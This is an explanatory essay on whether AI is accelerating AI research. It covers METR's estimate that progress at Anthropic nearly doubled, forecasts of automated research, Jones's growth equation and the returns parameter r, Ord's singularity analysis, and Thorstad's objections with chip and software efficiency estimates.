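Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the study's finding that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that reading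 everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week.

A better measure of AI's contribution is how much faster it makes the models themselves improve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with that model the same month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

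METR's study inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave a higher estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, although Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models the company hadn't yet released.

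Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI progress is fastest on such tasks. In addition, the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

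METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. Taken at face value, it nearly reconciles the two findings. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, still short of twofold. The remaining difference is well within the error of either estimate. Outsiders can't narrow it, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

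How one reads the number also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

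A doubling mainly from AI assistance is large, given that AI still needs people for every important decision. METR was told that most research at Anthropic progressed with AI's help rather than by AI working alone. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns premise.

### Would better evidence settle the dispute?

People who agree about today's automation can still expect very different things from it. CSET's workshop traced this to four pictures of what happens as AI takes over more tasks:

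- In the explosive version, AI does a growing share of the work, and faster research soon removes whatever obstacles remain. The boost to productivity goes from 20 per cent to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more.
- In the version that fizzles, automation spreads just as far, but the returns are too weak to keep the process going.
- In the version based on Amdahl's law, computer scientists' name for the limit that unautomated work sets on overall speed, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but can't invent research programmes or operate data centres.
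- In the "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, with humans still at the centre of it.

All four look similar in the early years. Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates another batch of tasks, people who expect fast progress see a step towards automating the rest, while people who expect slow progress reply that the remaining tasks are harder to specify and check.

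CSET nevertheless listed signs to watch for, and some have since appeared. One was a shift in hiring away from junior engineers. At Anthropic, the share of beginners among technical hires fell from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026. But iXBT points out that the company was also growing quickly and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause. Another sign was people moving to new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones. The growth in supervising agents fits this, but it supports the third and fourth pictures about equally, since supervision could be a lasting or a temporary bottleneck.

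A third sign was a wider gap between the models a company uses and those it sells. In 2025 most researchers interviewed by Transformer thought companies' best internal models were at most one release ahead of the public ones. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026, and the acceleration is much clearer when they are included. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore notice a speed-up late.

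The most useful measurements would be of the tasks at the top of CSET's "ladder", which rises from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, then setting the direction of research. In 2025 CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. It warned that there might be little data on them until shortly before AI could do everything, and suggested tracking how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. By that measure the evidence somewhat favours the optimists, since AI went from helping with code to designing whole experiments, under favourable conditions, in about a year.

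### When might AI do all of it?

Forecasts of automated research differ partly because forecasters define it differently. OpenAI has announced a target rather than a probability. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his estimate in May 2026, as The Decoder reported. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at forecasting, in spring 2026.

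| Forecaster | What AI has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work as a "true automated AI researcher" | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | Build its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
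| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

A company could meet OpenAI's target while people still chose the research priorities, but this would not satisfy Clark's definition. The institute's definition is far stricter than Clark's, because a system could do all of AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher. Someone could therefore accept both Clark's date and the institute's, provided they thought that skill at AI research carries over slowly to other work. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

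The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, starts with a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. In April 2026 it estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Rough extrapolations from this trend depend heavily on the doubling time and the task length chosen. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach them in early 2028 and spring 2030.

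METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study, said only that AI might match human researchers on projects lasting months "in under a decade". More recently, informed forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

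Such extrapolations assume that AI will learn the remaining tasks as quickly as it learned the earlier ones. Coding came first partly because developers can train models on programs that are checked automatically, but nobody can check a choice of research question that quickly. AI could therefore improve at choosing questions much more slowly than its time horizon grows, and a model that can finish a year-long programming project alone might still need someone to decide which project is worth doing.

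## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

Engineers use computer chips to run the tools that design better chips, which GovAI gives as an example of an older feedback loop. Computing power has grown quickly for decades, but at a fairly steady rate. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a feedback loop does not by itself determine the pattern of growth. Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on how much progress extra researchers bring and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. The returns premise is a claim about the balance between these two factors.

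### Jones's equation

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

In models of AI, *A* is software efficiency, so when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* (delta) is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.

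The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number *β* (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

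growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of software efficiency halves each time efficiency quadruples. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that real economies had grown steadily because the number of researchers had grown too.

AI changes the equation because software then supplies the labour. Let *C* be the amount of compute that runs AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the labour is compute times efficiency, *L* = *CA*, and the growth rate becomes

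growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed, so *δ* and *C*^*λ* don't change, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the last exponent. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves. If *λ* is smaller, it falls. If they are equal, software improves exponentially.

The same condition can be written as *r* = *λ*/*β* > 1, where the returns parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the research workforce *L* grows exponentially and software efficiency *A* improves at a steady rate. Then *L*^*λ* and *A*^*β* must grow equally fast, so each doubling of *L* (and of the total effort so far) comes with *λ*/*β* doublings of *A*. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. With the same chips, that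 more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If *r* is 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is the exponent of *A* in the formula for d*A*/d*t* once AI does the research. Ord's *r* and the returns parameter both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they generally differ elsewhere. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, the returns parameter is 1.2 and Ord's *r* is 1.1.

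### Accelerating slowly and fading fast

Each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*λ* − *β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for *λ* = 0.6 and three values of *β*.

| | *β* = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 | *β* = 0.6, *r* = 1 | *β* = 0.75, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.933 times as long | The same | 1.11 times as long |
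| Tenth doubling, compared with the first | 0.54 times as long | The same | 2.5 times as long |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 times the first | 10 times the first | 16.7 times the first |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 14.9 times the first | Infinite | Infinite |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If both loops start at the same speed, the accelerating one completes ten doublings in a little under half the time the fading one needs.

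The two loops may start at different speeds, because the starting speed depends on *δ* and *C*, which *r* leaves out. Suppose the first doubling takes a month in the fading case and a year in the accelerating one. The fading loop then achieves a thousandfold improvement in under 17 months, while the accelerating loop takes seven and a half years. The accelerating loop catches up after more than twelve years, when both programs are about 200 million times as efficient as at the start. Forethought's simulation allows for limits anywhere from a millionfold improvement upwards, so efficiency might reach its limit before the accelerating loop catches up.

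The threshold at *r* = 1 therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. Similarly, Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, every year would bring a decade of human-speed progress, but the shape of the curve would not have changed.

*r* also doesn't determine how sharply the pace changes. With *λ* at 0.3 and *β* at 0.25, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the last, and the first ten together take 8.6 times as long as the first alone.

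Ord warns that the long-run behaviour of these models is extremely sensitive to *r* near the threshold of 1, while measurements of AI progress are too rough to show whether a loop with *r* close to 1 will eventually run away. The time needed for the first thousandfold improvement is easier to estimate, because moving from *r* = 1.2 to *r* = 0.8 changes it by a factor of only about 2.2. Uncertainty about the starting speed could easily matter more than uncertainty about *r* here.

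Growth in the stock of chips can also keep a loop with *r* below 1 from fading. In the third column of the table, the growth rate of software efficiency settles where 0.15 times that rate equals 0.6 times the growth rate of chips. Software efficiency then grows four times as fast as the stock of chips. If chips doubled every two years, software efficiency would double every six months.

### Are many weak researchers as good as one strong one?

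The step *L* = *CA* treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a poor researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

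His own model uses two quantities. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability, *α* (alpha), is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. People do the remaining share, 1 − *α*, and they limit the whole. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research can't exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, and *σ* (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a lack of work on others. If *σ* is close to 0, extra work can't make up for missing work, and automating nine tenths of the tasks multiplies research by at most ten, which is the strict bottleneck of Amdahl's law. The limit rises to a factor of 100 if *σ* is 0.5, and to about 370 if it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

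Efficiency and capability each have a returns parameter, and the lower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that people still do hold up progress. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so the automated workforce is spread across more tasks without growing.

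In this model, progress can accelerate even though the share of tasks that AI can do never reaches 100 per cent, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. The automation premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be. Showing that some research task will always need a person doesn't refute an explosion, because acceleration depends on how quickly such tasks become a smaller part of the work.

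Tadepalli's own objection still partly applies to his model. He counts a better answer to the same task as a gain in efficiency, so quantity can still replace quality within each task. He acknowledges this, but finds it easier to accept for one task than for AI research as a whole. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training.

### Growth spurts

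The exponents in Jones's equation can change, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for acceleration at a single moment. With people and chips held fixed, progress is accelerating if a 1 per cent rise in software's efficiency makes software improve more than 1 per cent faster, counting every route by which the gain feeds back. If the speed-up is less than 1 per cent, progress is fizzling out.

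They add the strengths of two routes. In the first, existing software makes further discoveries easier or harder without any AI researcher, which contributes 1 − *β* in Jones's equation. In the second, greater efficiency raises AI capability, which speeds up research. The strength of this route is the product of the strengths of its two steps, so one weak step weakens the whole route. For example, if 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent, the route contributes only 0.3.

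Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some kinds of improvement than others, which could cause a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends by itself. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and improving it further can never make training twice as efficient. A spurt can also end because what is being improved nears its limit. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

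The biggest gains may come where results are easy to check, for example in running a finished model at lower cost, with smaller gains from redesigning the network. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code could be part of a brief spurt, since it depended on how inefficient the code was at the start.

### Can growth be faster than exponential without becoming infinite?

In the first column of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the equation has a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a formula for the latest date at which it can occur. Let *I* be capability and suppose that it rises at a speed of at least *a* × *I*^*p*, where *a* is a constant and *p* is above 1. Starting from a level *I*₀, capability becomes infinite no later than

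*T* = *I*₀^(1 − *p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

When the speed is exactly *a* × *I*^*p*, the time *I* takes to reach infinity is 1 divided by the product of *p* − 1 and the initial growth rate. At an initial rate of 50 per cent a year, this is 2 years if *p* is 2, but 20 years if *p* is 1.1, as in the first column. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, *I* never reaches infinity.

A power of *A* is a convenient choice of formula, and it leaves nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Other formulas do. Ord's example is

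d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

where log *A*, the natural logarithm, rises by the same amount every time *A* doubles. This could describe *A* researchers who each contribute a little more as the community grows, because they pick up ideas from one another. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 25 million after two, and after three it has 21 digits. It grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred this form for that reason, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

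On its own this would matter little, because *A* × log *A* lies in a very narrow band of formulas. Ord's stronger argument is about generation time, the time one cycle of the loop takes, which differential equations like these leave out.

Ord proves that when growth comes in rounds, a singularity requires two things. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition. And capability must eventually pass every finite level. Neither requirement can make up for a failure of the other, as a comparison of two imaginary loops shows:

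- In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, an amount that itself explodes. There is no singularity, because the rounds add up to an infinite time.
- In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds just 1/*n* to capability. There is a singularity, after about a hundred years.

The first loop would be astonishing within a few years, while the second is extremely slow for most of that century. Whether a loop reaches a singularity is therefore a poor test of whether an explosion is dangerous or even fast. The theorem does show that the mathematical infinity comes almost entirely from shorter rounds rather than bigger gains.

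In Solomonoff's early model, each generation of computers halves the time that digital researchers need to develop the next, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec found in work from 1999 and 2003 that a much weaker speed-up can be enough. Suppose the first round of development takes a year and the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 1, 1/4, 1/9, … years, which add up to about 1.64 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, … years, which have no finite total.

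Both men assumed that each round takes the same amount of work. Ord points out that better chips have required ever more researchers and money, and that a factory can't switch to a new generation of chips arbitrarily fast.

A falling doubling time isn't enough for a singularity. A round of self-improvement that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If every round takes a month but multiplies capability by a factor that grows without limit, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet capability is finite on every date.

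### What an explosion might look like over time

Ord thinks generation times can't shrink below some minimum. He gives examples of loops that take decades (replacing today's most advanced way of printing chips), months (improving pretraining) and seconds (improving the program around a model that lets it use tools). The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to stop producing gains if nothing else improves.

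Eth and Davidson (2025) are more hopeful about the loops that take months. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that better algorithms can shorten training runs, so each generation may take less time than the last. Ord accepts that the loops could become much shorter but doubts they could shrink indefinitely.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of self-improvement raises capability by 10 per cent. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes a fifth less time than the one before. With no minimum time per round, infinitely many rounds would take 30 months in total. Now suppose no round can take less than half a month. The process reaches that minimum after twelve rounds and about 28 months, when capability is only about three times its starting level. From then on, it completes 24 rounds a year, and capability grows nearly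 tenfold every year, compared with 21 per cent a year at the initial pace.

This example follows the phases that Ord considers plausible. Before AI contributes much, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a far higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling, either of intelligence itself or of the kind of hardware and software in use. Growth is steepest after the rounds stop getting shorter, so evidence that progress has stopped accelerating would not show that the explosion was over.

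The early phases would also be hard to interpret. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on in equal steps, it would never reach a singularity, but a simple power-law model fitted to the first three months would suggest one. Ord argues that no finite stretch of data can show whether a singularity will occur without strong assumptions about the formula growth follows, because the condition for a singularity concerns the entire future path. He proposes that AI companies report their generation times, meaning how long each round of self-improvement takes, which would at least show whether rounds are getting shorter.

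### Does greater efficiency make AI more intelligent?

Most of these models describe an efficiency explosion, which increases the number of AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Inferring an explosion of intelligence in general from them requires the breadth premise.

The best reason to accept it is that developers can use efficiency gains to make models more capable. When training becomes more efficient, Eth and Davidson note, a developer can train a larger model on the same chips, and larger models tend to gain new skills. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could translate, write working code and hold a conversation, whereas GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. OpenAI had not set out to improve these skills one at a time.

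But GPT-3 also learned from far more text than GPT-2, and more efficient software doesn't supply text about things nobody has written down. Ord doubts that unlimited compute would make systems with today's designs and training excel at tasks that have no clean way to score the results.

Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capability in two. Narrow capability is whatever helps to improve AI software, and broad capability is what matters for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back, so it can accelerate by itself. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain passes through to it, and on whether that share holds up. In the accelerating case from the table, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 0.1 per cent. If the same gain also reduces the pass-through by more than 0.1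 per cent, growth in broad capability keeps slowing even as software efficiency accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the split is too simple. Like AI research, much of mathematics and programming is easy to check, so even a narrow explosion would reach well beyond AI companies. Some of its gains might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. Chalmers's reply, that an AI can be bad at chemistry and still build another AI that is good at it, also applies here.

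The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures improvement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent, which are also a valid measure, have grown exponentially, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds.

Jafari and colleagues name their choice of measure as a limitation, but claim that their exponent *p* stays the same under any order-preserving rescaling of the individual benchmark losses. This can't be right in general, because taking logarithms, as Ord does, preserves order but can change *p*. A quantity that grows exponentially has *p* = 1, while its logarithm grows linearly and has *p* = 0. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

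Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. Its reliability rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, while the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system stops failing, its reliability reaches 100 per cent and the number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long they were. Such a system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality.

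METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed also depends on the index's scale, because placing the higher scores closer together or further apart would change the estimated speedup.

Measuring AI progress in years avoids the problem of choosing a scale. If AI systems in 2030 had the abilities that human researchers working without AI would have given them by 2040, they would be ten years ahead on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But someone has to estimate what human researchers would have achieved alone, and this gets harder the longer AI has been helping them. The lead may also differ between abilities, with AI ten years ahead in programming, for example, and one year ahead in running clinical trials.

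## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Hardly anyone who has studied the returns premise denies that improvements to AI get harder to find. The dispute is about whether the difficulty grows faster than AI adds to the research effort. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks it does. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about what happens after that.

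He argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. An explosion that fits three years of progress into one and then fades would fall far short of that, so his reasons may be good ones against a long explosion but weak against a short one.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad first argues that an intelligence explosion has a low prior probability, because fast growth usually slows down, and that the claim therefore needs strong evidence. In 1960, a model of population growth implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a fair reason to be cautious about predictions of machines that exceed us as we exceed mice. It is a weaker reason to doubt that three years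 of progress could happen in one, because METR has already estimated that progress at one company nearly doubled in speed.

His central reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

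Thorstad accepts that rising difficulty may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He worries that even a small increase in difficulty becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the AI workforce also grows with each round. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, then after ten doublings the next one takes 58 times as much work as the first, but the same chips run 1,024 times as many AI researchers.

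His third reason is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times as fast. That limit would rule out a thousandfold acceleration but still allow ten years of progress in one year. Some of his examples, such as mining and building factories, matter more for chips than for software.

The same is true of most of the physical constraints he lists. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, extra power risks overheating them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars, but a software loop runs on chips that already exist. Software also has limits. Thorstad suggests that algorithms studied for decades may already be close to theirs, though he doesn't estimate how far neural networks are from theirs.

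Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

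That is a good reason to doubt that machine intelligence will explode just because some technical quantity does. But whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. The argument also matters less for the number of AI researchers, which rises in proportion to efficiency.

### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that the example covers only a single, unusually favourable moment, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example is evidence about design ability, not intelligence. Even as evidence about design ability it is weak, because Turing may have been far better at design than the average person, and it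 isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

These objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad doesn't need them to, because he thinks the burden of proof lies with Chalmers.

Thorstad examines five of Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving an AI system, to stay low. He finds three plausible but too modest: engineers could quickly improve the first simulation of a human brain, a system could read more, and it could run on more hardware. None of these obviously leads to superintelligence. Humanity already has access to the whole Library of Congress, for example, and he notes that this has helped only to a limited extent. He calls the other two reasons, a single brilliant software insight and a switch to a more general way of reasoning, restatements of the hope that an explosion will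 happen.

He also says Bostrom misread history by assuming that the effort behind past progress in computing was roughly constant. In fact it grew enormously.

### What the chip figures show

The evidence for that growth comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. As Thorstad reports it, research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the growth rate divided by the research effort, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate held steady over that period, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, so the research effort must have risen eighteenfold.

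The figure sounds like strong evidence against an explosion, but it leaves out how much chips improved. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. The returns parameter is therefore roughly

*r* = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

This is far above the threshold of 1. (The definition of *r* uses cumulative effort, but cumulative and yearly effort grow at the same rate when growth is exponential.) Eth and Davidson give similar values in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about 7 times for hardware in general and about 5 times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

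The correction also changes the result of Bostrom's equation less than Thorstad suggests. If capability means transistor count, it rose about 3 million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so the effort needed for each additional unit of capability fell by a factor of about 165,000. It would have fallen 3 million-fold if effort had stayed constant, as Bostrom assumed. With the corrected figure, and with AI supplying effort in proportion to capability, capability grows at a rate proportional to about *I*^1.8 instead of *I*² and still reaches infinity in a finite time.

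Thorstad's conclusion follows only if capability grows in proportion to the logarithm of the transistor count. In that case, capability rose by equal steps while the effort behind each step grew eighteenfold, and the equation gives slower than exponential growth. So the chip data can support either side, depending on whether a million times more computing provides a million times more research labour or raises intelligence by just a few steps. For a workforce of AI copies, a million times more labour is closer to the truth, at least until extra copies have no useful work left.

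### How fast does AI software improve?

Chips are only a precedent for the software loop, where the relevant measure is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Forethought collects several estimates of this. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Rougher studies covering shorter periods found faster progress in translation, where the compute needed halved every 4 to 6 months, and in the games Go (every 4 months) and Dota (every 25 days).

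Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of fixed ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of the drop. Forethought settles on an efficiency doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running.

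Cunningham and colleagues report that more recent estimates vary more widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining progress was 3-fold a year. Parker Whitfill and colleagues found 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, while Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process was 10-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining progress depends on model size, at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

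Gundlach's finding matters for a loop with fixed chips. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it from whatever improvement growing compute doesn't explain. If many new algorithms help only at a larger scale, they would have brought much less without the extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is as large as *T*, better algorithms do nothing until someone buys more chips. But there is a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies were scaling up and had little reason to look for any other kind. An automated workforce on fixed chips would have every reason to look.

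### Estimates of *r* for software

To get from the speed of progress to *r*, one also has to know how fast research effort grew. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates for Epoch AI, and Forethought compares them with a rough one of its own for algorithms in general:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for optimising under constraints) | 1.1 |
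| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for image recognition, whose 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is the weakest. It is a median improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The median also doesn't show that close to half of the types of algorithm barely improved.

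Epoch's preliminary work suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. One can check this roughly by dividing the time research effort takes to double by the time software takes to double. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, which means it doubled every 8 to 12 months. If software doubled every 8 months, *r* is between about 1 and 1.5. Using Epoch's whole confidence interval for software widens the range to 0.5 to 2.4. This is only a sanity check, since the two sets of figures cover different years, but it shows how little we can conclude from the data.

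Headcount is a poor measure of research effort because some staff don't do research, and the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew. The image-recognition estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

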